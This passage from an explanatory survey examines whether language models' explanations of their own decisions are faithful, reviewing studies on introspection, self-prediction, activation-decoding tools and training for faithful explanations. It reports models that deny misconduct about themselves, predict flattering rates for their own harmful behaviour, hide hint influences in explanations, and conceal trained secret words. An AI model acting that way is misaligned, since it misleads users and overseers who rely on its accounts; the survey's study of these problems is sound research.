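The volunteers' notes suggest how an explanation can help or mislead. One volunteer read that a US programme gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible pupils, and correctly applied the eligibility condition to a question about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail led a volunteer to replace a correct first guess with a wrong one.

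### Why machine readers seem to gain more

Hong and Roth gave the same kind of task to two language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5, and 15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. These gains are hard to compare with the 2 points for people, because the models could decline to guess and each refusal counted as an error.

On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 answered 77% of the time without GPT-4's explanation of its reasoning and 92% of the time with it, and declined the rest. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin on the questions it declined, it would have scored about 78% without the explanation and 85% with it, a gain of about 7 points instead of 15. The explanations did help GPT-4.1 answer more questions without becoming less accurate,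 but the published gains overstate its lead over people who had to answer every question.

Some of the gain in Mayne and colleagues' study also came from correcting the machine readers' tendency to expect a new answer whenever the facts changed. On pairs where the model's answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Hong and Roth's volunteers often assumed that similar questions would get the same answer, so people may need less of this correction.

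Explanations also helped less when readers were already accurate. The three weaker machine readers improved by 11 to 12 points, while the stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, improved by about 5. A doctor who already predicts a model well from experience might also gain little, although no doctors took part.

Tests that use a language model as the reader can also underestimate an explanation if the model doesn't use it. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had fairly small language models predict the decisions of separate text-sorting programs. On several tasks, the models got more than 70% right from the task and the possible labels alone. Explanations changed their predictions little, apparently because the models were solving the task themselves. For one group of biographies, an explanation that linked dentists to "teeth" did no better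 than one built around "Professor" and "Faculty". Poché and colleagues caution that larger models might behave differently.

Like people, language models can become more confident in their predictions without becoming more accurate. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 predicted which of four size categories another system would choose. They were right 39% of the time when given a written account, technical scores and performance figures, and 36% of the time when given none of these. That difference could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 3.33 to 3.92.

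It is unclear how well a machine reader can stand in for a person. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implied almost as often as people agreed with each other. But in Hong and Roth's study, machine and human predictions matched only about 60% of the time on yes/no questions. Nearly all the evidence that self-explanations help with prediction comes from machine readers, and the one direct comparison in people found a gain too small to distinguish from zero. That comparison used general-knowledge questions and an older model, so people might do better with the short lists of medical or financial facts that Mayne and colleagues used.

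### Predicting the answer without knowing the cause

A reader can make good predictions from an explanation that names the wrong cause. Suppose a bank's model decides by postcode, but its explanations cite income. In 90 of 100 related applications, the applicant has either a low income and a postcode the model penalises, or a high income and a postcode it doesn't. A reader who believes the explanation will predict 90 decisions correctly. If the same reader would get 60 right without it, the explanation adds 30 correct predictions out of a possible 40, a normalized gain of 75%, even though income has no effect on the decisions.

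The reader would have got every prediction wrong if the tester had picked only applications where income and postcode pointed to opposite decisions. Mayne and colleagues drew their cases from existing datasets, which keeps the cases realistic but can also preserve correlations like the one between income and postcode. An edit test that changed only the postcode would reveal that the explanation was false.

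A true explanation can also fail to help a reader predict the model's next answer. Chen and colleagues imagine a model that explains an answer by claiming that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader will expect it to answer that pigs can use them. If the model does not class pigs as omnivores, it may answer no and still be consistent with its explanation. In another dilemma from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked between two groups "arbitrarily". If that was true, the explanation was faithful but gave the reader no basis for predicting the model's next choice.

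The related questions therefore matter as much as the explanations. In Hong and Roth's study, people without explanations predicted correctly 82% of the time when the follow-up only changed a word such as "all" to "some", but 36% when it supposed that some fact about the world were different. An explanation can help little if the question is already very easy or asks about a condition that the explanation never mentions. Mayne and colleagues also found that the normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B shrank steadily as the two cases differed in more facts, up to five.

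General knowledge also complicates these tests, because a reader who knows the right answer can often guess the model's. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which studied people predicting an AI system that wasn't a language model, avoided this by using a task where neither expertise nor intuition would help, so participants had to learn the system's rule from the explanations. This tests understanding more cleanly, but doctors bring medical knowledge to a model's explanations. A clinic that wants to know whether explanations help its own doctors would need to have them predict the model's answers for patients like the ones they see.

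## Does a model know how it decides, or describe how a typical model would?

When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with another model's, readers kept about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what they had learned must have applied to both models. A model's explanation of its own decision could likewise be right because it describes what models have in common. A doctor can guess that an unfamiliar colleague takes chest pain seriously, and a language model can make a similar guess about itself because it has learned from a great deal of text about doctors and AI systems. The guess may be correct, but it will miss whatever is unusual about the particular model, such as a preference for applicants of one religion.

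### Can a second run report on the first?

Sarkar argues that models cannot explain themselves because of how they produce text. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, producing the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", which again predicts one token after another to satisfy the latest request. A true account would have to refer to what produced the answer, such as the model's internal activity at the time. If the model cannot access that information while writing the explanation, it cannot include it. In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the reasons in a single request may change the answer, but the reasons still have no connection to the mechanism. Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe.

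Sarkar illustrates the danger with New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, but its reply that the cases were real had no more authority than its first answer.

The argument depends on the "if", which there are reasons to doubt. The second run uses the same adjustable numbers as the first, so whatever made the model sensitive to chest pain is still there. The second run can also use intermediate results from the first. A model computes internal values for each token it reads, and at later tokens it can use many of the earlier values. The values for a token depend only on the text up to that point, so what the model computed about the patient before it answered remains available while it explains the answer.

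A model may be able to access information about how it made a decision without using that information to explain it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and the answer may vary from task to task. If a bank officer pastes yesterday's decision into a different model and asks for the reasons, that model has no access to how the original model made the decision.

As described earlier, Claude said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, which is a correct method but not the one it used. It combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. If the estimate were 88 to 97 and the last digit were 5, for example, only 95 would fit, and Claude would not need to carry the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but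 had to find its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head". If so, it learned calculating and explaining as separate skills.

The same research found that the model's written reasoning matched its calculation in one case. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity representing an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of it. This suggests that Claude did not do the calculation, but their method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, so they could have missed it.

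### What could an outsider work out?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you tell them. The paper sets two conditions for a language model to have privileged access to a fact. An observer who sees only the model's inputs and outputs must be unable to recover the fact reliably, and the model must be able to, because its internal state contains it.

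To test whether a model has special knowledge of itself, a researcher therefore needs to compare its report with an outsider's answer to the same question, based on the same evidence. If the outsider is just as accurate, the model's report may still be useful, but it doesn't show special self-knowledge.

Comşa and Shanahan use a looser standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They count a report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Their example was temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Text is predictable at low temperatures and erratic at high ones. A model wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged, apparently correctly, whether its temperature was high or low.

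Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with the example of a patient whose temperature is taken while they sleep. The patient wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, but anyone else who read it could do the same. To test whether models were also relying on evidence available to anyone, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at a range of sampling temperatures, then to judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its prompt and sentence, and neither kind of judgement beat chance.

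Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. A model introspects only if it gets information about its internal state more reliably than any outsider could using the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because engineers with full access to a model might eventually work out the same information by analysing it. A model that could report this information using little computation would still be useful to them.

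### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour. To test self-prediction, they gave the model a prompt and asked about a property of the reply it would write, such as its second character or whether it would favour a short-term option. The model had to answer without first writing the reply or any reasoning. If it would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji", the correct answer for the second character is "u".

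At first, models did about as well as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The table shows how often each predictor was right on sets of prompts that were not in the training data.

| Model whose replies they predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
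|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. More examples of Llama's behaviour did not raise its accuracy above about 35%. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's own behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

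Binder and colleagues suspect that the model begins to compute its reply internally and derives the property from the result. This would explain why the skill disappears with longer replies. Models could not usefully predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive, or what they would name a story's main character. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?", which users might care about more. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

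Even the successes involve predicting only what a model will answer, not why. A model could correctly predict that it will decline a loan without any information about which fact in the application led to that decision.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also question whether the outsider was a fair comparison. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, so one might predict itself better than the other can merely because its general habits match the ones being predicted. A better outsider would be a nearly identical model, and the 21 models in the study included some that differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

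One study used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, it measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce, then asked the model which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Instead, the match between one model's answers and another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no added advantage when a model was compared with itself. Even then, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on predicting the next word gave the same result.

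The two studies are compatible, because Song, Mahowald and Hu did not train their models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before such training. However, Binder and colleagues did not compare each model with a nearly identical one, so the size of the advantage they found for self-prediction is uncertain. This is less of a problem for the test in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed, since its predictions changed too.

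Other evidence comes from altering a model's internal activity. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) credits Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access in 2025, when models sometimes detected a concept that a researcher had inserted directly into that activity. Someone who saw only the text could not have known about the insertion. But detecting an inserted concept is much less than explaining a medical prediction.

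### Reporting how much each factor counts

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues taught models the preferences of 100 imaginary people and asked the models how much weight they gave each factor in a choice, which is closer to asking for a reason. Each character always chose between two options of the same kind, such as flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight from −100 to 100.

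The character prefers whichever option has the higher score, which is the sum of each attribute's weight multiplied by its value on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 80 for natural light and −40 for floor area, and two flats are equal in everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, flat A has 0.5 for light and 0.2 for area, while flat B has 0.7 and 0.9:

flat A: 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.2 = 32

flat B: 80 × 0.7 − 40 × 0.9 = 20

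Macbeth picks flat A, although most people would prefer B, which is both lighter and larger.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character. The weights never appeared in the training data, and because they were random, the models could not guess them from common sense. The researchers then had each model make new choices and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the weights that best explained those choices. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.

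In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. They could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from those choices. The table shows the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights implied by their choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented preferences, reports from the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
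| Invented preferences, after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Invented preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained choices, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained choices, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first row is a control. The original models had not learned the preferences, and their reports were almost uncorrelated with the learned weights. After the models learned the preferences, the correlation was about 0.5. The square of a correlation is the share of variation accounted for, so these reports accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the real weights. At a correlation of 0.75, the share is 56%.

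To get from 0.5 to 0.75, the researchers ran a second round of training. They showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves, so each test covered weights that this round had not shown them. The last two rows cover 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not invented, such as Jean Valjean choosing between cereals. The models made these choices using their own assumptions, and their reports still improved.

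The experiment shows that a model can give a partly accurate, numerical account of factors that drive its choices, even when common sense would suggest the wrong ones. Plunkett and colleagues don't call this introspection, because learning to choose by certain weights might also have disposed the models to state those weights, without any looking inward. The experiment also doesn't establish privileged access. An outsider could have estimated the weights from the same 5,000 training choices by logistic regression, much as the researchers did with the models' new choices.

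### Describing broader habits

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) got much worse results when they asked models about their behaviour in general. They compared 12 versions of nine models, testing three of them both with and without extra reasoning. Their nine evaluations covered behaviours such as discriminating between people, lying under pressure, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored and breaking a company's rules.

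Each evaluation measured how often a model did something in different situations. One measured how often it abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. The model then predicted its own rate for each subject, and the score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, in any subject, so its predictions don't help identify the subjects where it gives in most.

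Blandfort and Pawar also varied whom the question was about and how much information came with it. The table gives average correlations across models and evaluations.

| Information in the question | The model about itself | The model about capable AI agents in general | Average of other models about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

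Self-reports based only on a description were nearly useless. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but predictions about AI agents in general reached 0.28. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the general question was not clearly better, but asking about the model itself had no detectable benefit.

The 0.35 in the last column is less striking than it looks, since averaging several predictions tends to cancel out their errors. Another comparison avoids this problem. Each model's predictions about itself matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with average correlations of 0.25 and 0.27 respectively.

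Records of past behaviour gave the same result. When models were given their own measured rates in other situations, their predictions reached 0.19. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. The records were useful, but models had no advantage in using records of their own behaviour.

One possible excuse is that the models behave so similarly that there was nothing individual to report. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by estimating how much of each model's behaviour its peers could not account for:

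individual share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. If *r* were 0.6 and *c* 0.9, the individual share would be 1 − 0.44, or 56%. The actual estimates ranged from about 4% for which academic subjects a model found hard to about 97% for following company rules while using tools. The self-reports about following company rules largely missed what was individual to the model.

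The models did predict better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given a description of the evaluation, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact questions. On the test of ability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves, so they were not just giving low numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs confirming, but the pattern is clear in their data.

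The self-reports of more advanced models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) scored only 0.02 higher on average than those of smaller models, though a modest improvement is within the margin of error. Fine-tuning four models on records of their own behaviour taught them to predict that behaviour in the form they had practised. But fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so their new descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before it. The skill also did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

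### Why the results differ

Plunkett and colleagues asked for five numbers about one kind of choice. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often something would happen across many situations, which they suggest is harder because no single calculation contains a rate across hundreds of prompts. A model may represent a property of one reply while it processes the prompt, so training can connect that property to words. But to report how often it gives in on legal questions, a model would need something like a tally, which it does not normally keep.

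The subject matter also differs. A model has no obvious reason to deny liking low ceilings, but a question about misconduct invites a denial. In one evaluation of misuse under pressure, models denied any misconduct when asked about themselves or another named model. They gave more varied and informative answers when asked the same question about AI agents in general.

Common sense cannot explain how Plunkett's original models accurately reported invented preferences, but it could explain accurate reports about untrained choices. If a model assumes that Jean Valjean wants cheap cereal, that assumption can guide both the choice and the report. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that this is why the larger Qwen models they tested reported their preferences better than chance before any fine-tuning. Such a report can be true, since the assumption influenced the choice, but another model with the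 same assumption might give the same report.

A bank officer is therefore more likely to learn how a model decides by asking how it weighs debt against income than by asking whether it treats applicants fairly. The answer about debt and income still needs testing, but the answer about fairness will probably be a somewhat flattering description of how AI systems usually behave.

### Looking for a link inside the model

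Behaviour alone cannot show whether a report came from the process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-32B for a link between the two, using the same kind of invented preferences as Plunkett. The model learned to follow the preferences before it could report them accurately. Early in training, its choices already followed them well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports were only weakly related to its choices (0.25). Later, its choices had improved only slightly (0.92), while its reports had become accurate (0.83). No one had trained it to report anything.

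A language model processes each token in a series of layers. In the later version, the learned preferences took effect five or six layers earlier than before. Atkinson and colleagues think this may have made them available to the mechanisms the model already had for verbal reports. When they forced a smaller, 40-layer model to store new preferences in only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were much more accurate than when it could use all 40.

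Their comparison of the parts used for choosing and for reporting, mentioned earlier, covered 32 pairs of fine-tuned models. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. This is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a model's account of itself can never be based on the mechanism. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score cannot show that a particular model's reports are false. An accurate model with a low score might even be producing correct reports through a process unrelated to how it chooses.

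Engineers can also bypass the model's own account and translate its internal activity into English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this in 2026, called a natural language autoencoder. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how it works:

1. Engineers record the model's internal activity at one point in its calculation, as a long list of numbers.
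2. One adapted copy of the model turns the numbers into a short English description.
3. A second adapted copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers.
4. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

For three Claude models, the rebuilt numbers captured roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. In one test, while Claude was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the numbers from both versions and used the difference to alter the model's activity. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

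Šekrst and Geld object that the reward depends on whether a description identifies the internal activity, not on whether the description is true. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that set off the activity, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The words alone might be enough to reconstruct the activity, so the claim about bad news could be false without lowering the reward. Researchers can check a claim about a rhyme by altering the activity and reading the next line, but they may have no independent record for checking a claim about a hidden aim.

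Results from a game with secret words are more encouraging. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models separately trained to conceal a word. The researchers recovered the word in most cases by translating into words the difference between such a model's internal activity and the original model's. These translations evidently contain information missing from the model's own replies. But naming a hidden word only identifies something in the activity, so the result doesn't answer Šekrst and Geld's objection about explanations of what the activity does.

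Anthropic is cautious about the descriptions too. According to Šekrst and Geld, it looks for recurring themes in them instead of relying on single claims, and checks its findings with other methods before fully trusting them. To a non-expert, such a description would look much like an ordinary self-explanation because it is just as fluent, and it carries the same risk of invented detail.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

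In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and explain those judgements using the context and general beliefs about how people decide. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar in language models.

Šekrst and Geld also describe an experiment on "choice blindness", which Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that these reasons were false only because they had recorded the original choice. Eftekharizadeh's models were in a similar position when they had to explain answers they had not given.

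Human reports are partly accurate, though. In a 2021 study by Rebouillat and colleagues, participants' reports of a choice depended partly on what they had actually decided and partly on misleading feedback, which had more influence when the internal evidence was weak. People can also describe fairly well how they weigh factors. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations as high as about 0.80 between the weights people report and the weights their choices reveal, with the highest coming from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came close to that figure, but only after training on examples of accurate reports.

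## Can training make self-explanations more faithful?

Plunkett and colleagues could train GPT-4o to report its preferences more accurately because they knew what those preferences were. For most decisions, no one knows the correct explanation. Two banks' models might decline the same applicant, one because of her missed payments and the other because of her debt. Citing her missed payments would be faithful for the first model but false for the second, so a developer can't train every model on a single set of correct explanations.

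The correct explanation can also change during training. A model uses the same adjustable numbers to decide and to explain, so training that changes its explanations may change its decisions too. Blandfort and Pawar's models, for example, learned to describe behaviour that training had already altered.

Researchers therefore get the answers from the model itself. They change something, record how the model reacts, and train it to report the result.

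### Finding the word that mattered most

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built approximate explanations by removing one word at a time. They used two sizes of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2. Suppose the model labels the sentence "I hate waking up early" as negative. The method then has five steps:

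1. Record the probability that the model gives to "negative".
2. Blank out one word and record how far that probability falls. Repeat this for every word.
3. Treat the word with the largest fall, here "hate", as the reason for the answer.
4. Write this up in one of three forms: the word itself, the sentence with the word blanked out, or a sentence that should reverse the answer, such as "I love waking up early".
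5. Fine-tune the model on 50,000 of these explanations, along with 10,000 examples from its earlier training so that it keeps its other skills.

An explanation counted as faithful if making the change it implied reversed the model's answer. Even the constructed explanations usually failed this test. When the larger model judged the mood of social media posts, removing the word given in the constructed explanation reversed the answer 30% of the time, compared with 13% for the word the model itself had named. This may be partly because many sentences have no single decisive word. For example, "I hate this awful weather" is still negative without "hate".

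Training on these imperfect examples still helped. On the same posts, the larger model's success rate rose from 14% to 26% for naming a word, from 11% to 20% for blanking one out, and from 30% to 60% for rewriting the sentence. Most other combinations of model, task and form of explanation also improved, but some got worse. For example, the smaller model's success rate at choosing words for news topics fell from 25% to 20%. Training on correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, brought little or no improvement.

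A model that learned to name important words in social media posts also became better at the other two forms of explanation. On two tasks outside its training, its success at naming important words rose by 7 and 4 percentage points. Training on the other two forms did not reliably help with new tasks.

### Reporting measurements of the model's internals

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used measurements of a model's internal activity as well as its answers. They trained models to report three kinds of fact:

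- **What a pattern of internal activity responds to.** If a pattern is strong for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description might be "city names".
- **What happens when someone alters that activity.** While the model completes "Paris is the capital of", researchers insert activity from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes to Italy.
- **What happens when someone removes part of the input.** In this case, it was a hint such as "Hint: B" after a multiple-choice question.

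The table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether Qwen3-8B's answer would change and what the new answer would be.

| Model making the prediction | Altered internal activity | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer in about half the cases, but before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Like the models in the edit tests, it failed to report the influence of hints unless trained to.

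Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead over Llama to privileged access. Llama did better than Qwen at describing patterns inside Llama, scoring 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions, while Qwen scored 70. This counts against a simpler explanation that would also fit the figures in the table, that Qwen is better than Llama at explaining any model. Two close relatives of that Llama model scored 77, so the advantage came from having similar internals rather than from being the same model. Song, Mahowald and Hu found much the same with judgements about grammar.

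In these experiments, a copy of the model was trained to explain the original, which stayed frozen. Strictly speaking, the copy was describing the model as it was before this training. Of the three kinds of fact, only the effect of a hint would mean much to a bank customer.

### Rewarding an explanation for mentioning what mattered

Users usually ask "why?" and leave the model to decide what to mention. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer this open question, using the edit test as a reward. An explanation scores 1 if it mentions an edit that changed the answer or leaves out an edit that did not, and 0 otherwise.

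In their example, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert "secretly" before "stayed", the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. Its explanation of the new answer earns the point only if it mentions "secretly".

The model writes 16 explanations for each case, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If four of the 16 mention "secretly", those four become more likely. If none do, all 16 score zero and the model learns nothing from that case. Half the edits in the data changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would get only half the points.

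Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on edits that either inserted words or suggested a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is B". The table gives Phi-CCT, the correlation between whether an edit changes the model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentions the edit. "Familiar tasks" are new questions from the tasks used in training.

| Edit | Model | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | Unseen tasks, before | Unseen tasks, after |
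|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Suggested answers | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training worked on familiar tasks for both models and both kinds of edit, but scores on unseen tasks were mostly low. The paper's best result on unseen tasks was 0.691, with suggested answers. Llama reached only 0.246 with the same kind of edit, and neither model got above 0.1 with inserted words. Training on suggested answers may transfer more easily because they follow a few fixed phrasings, whereas an inserted word could be anything.

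Learning to report one kind of edit barely helped models report the other. The paper's text says Llama scored 0.178 on reporting suggested answers after training on inserted words, and presents this as a sign that the model learned a general rule. But the paper's results table lists 0.178 for the opposite direction. It lists 0.057 for the direction described in the text, hardly more than the 0.038 before training. Qwen showed almost no transfer in either direction.

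The researchers also fine-tuned separate copies to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For Qwen, the correlation between its answers and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for inserted words, and from −0.05 to 0.59 for suggested answers. But when asked to explain their decisions, these copies still didn't mention the influences, and often wrote that the word had made no difference. A model can thus learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it in its explanations, so a user who only asks "why?" would not benefit.

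### Asking directly whether an edit would matter

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested direct questions more broadly in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. Their benchmark asks a model nine kinds of question about its own behaviour, such as whether an edit would change its answer, how likely it is to be right, and how often its replies would have some feature. The skill score subtracts what a simple guessing rule would achieve. If only 5% of edits change a model's answer, always saying "no change" is right 95% of the time but gets a skill score of 0.

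Even strong models mispredicted their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a school maths problem correctly, answering 623. After the researchers added a short, misleading statement to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Yet when the researchers showed each model the edit and asked whether it would change the final answer, both predicted that it would not. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance that its code would use certain built-in functions at 92%, reasoning that it would very likely use one called "max". It used any of these functions in only one of five attempts.

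To create training questions, Zeng and colleagues had another language model propose edits to examples from about 100 public datasets, then ran the edited prompts to see what happened. They rewarded Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B for correct predictions about themselves. All three models became better at these predictions overall, on datasets excluded from training. Training on one kind of question often improved predictions on others, but not always. Fine-tuning on the correct answers, without a reward, did not reliably improve predictions on other kinds of question.

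The researchers do not interpret these gains as introspection, because a model trained to explain another model sometimes explained it better than that model explained itself. For example, Qwen could predict Llama's reactions to edits better than Llama could. GPT-OSS and Qwen had an advantage in predicting themselves on one kind of question, but the pattern was not consistent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better general knowledge of how language models react to edits.

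### Keeping up with a model that changes

Cheah's and Zeng's teams mostly measured a model's reactions once, before training, and kept using those measurements as the model changed. Cheah's team warns that this may have affected their scores, since they did not check how much the model's decisions had changed. Zeng's team tried updating the measurements during training and found no significant difference.

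Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens to a model's reports when its behaviour moves away from the training answers. They used three tasks:

- multiple-choice questions with a hint
- moral judgements of stories from Reddit, where the instructions framed the story in the first or third person
- requests that the model might refuse depending on the user's stated role

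For each task, the researchers recorded whether the original Qwen3-8B changed its response when they removed the hint, framing or role. They then trained the model to report those results and penalised it for departing from its original behaviour.

The model's behaviour still changed somewhat during training, so some of the fixed training answers were true of the original model but not of the trained one. In those cases, the trained model's reports matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although no one had trained it on that behaviour.

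In a control experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to describe the changed model's behaviour with hints. The copy was correct 78.5% of the time, while the changed model was correct about 88% of the time, even though its own training answers were out of date. This is stronger evidence of privileged access than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, because both models started as the original Qwen and the copy was trained on the right answers.

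The effect depended on a penalty that kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without it, the behaviour changed much more, and the reports fitted the original model better than the trained one. This may help explain why Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuned models gave partly outdated descriptions of themselves.

In another test, the researchers regenerated the training answers at every step and made some wrong on purpose. The reports followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the answers were right, but no longer did at 60%. The effect also persisted when all the training answers described Llama, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Llama agreed with Qwen in only 53% of cases, so this result doesn't fit a simple 70% threshold. The researchers say they don't yet know exactly when the effect appears.

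The reports could also cover behaviour learned in separate training. Alongside the explanation training, the model learned answers to nonsense questions that no model could have seen before. It then correctly reported how hints affected its answers to those questions 90.5% of the time, without having seen any explanations for them. A developer might use such reports to notice when ordinary training has made a model more likely to flatter users. So far, each model has been trained to explain only one kind of factor and has answered in fixed wording, such as "The response would change to B".

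### What happens when training punishes the words

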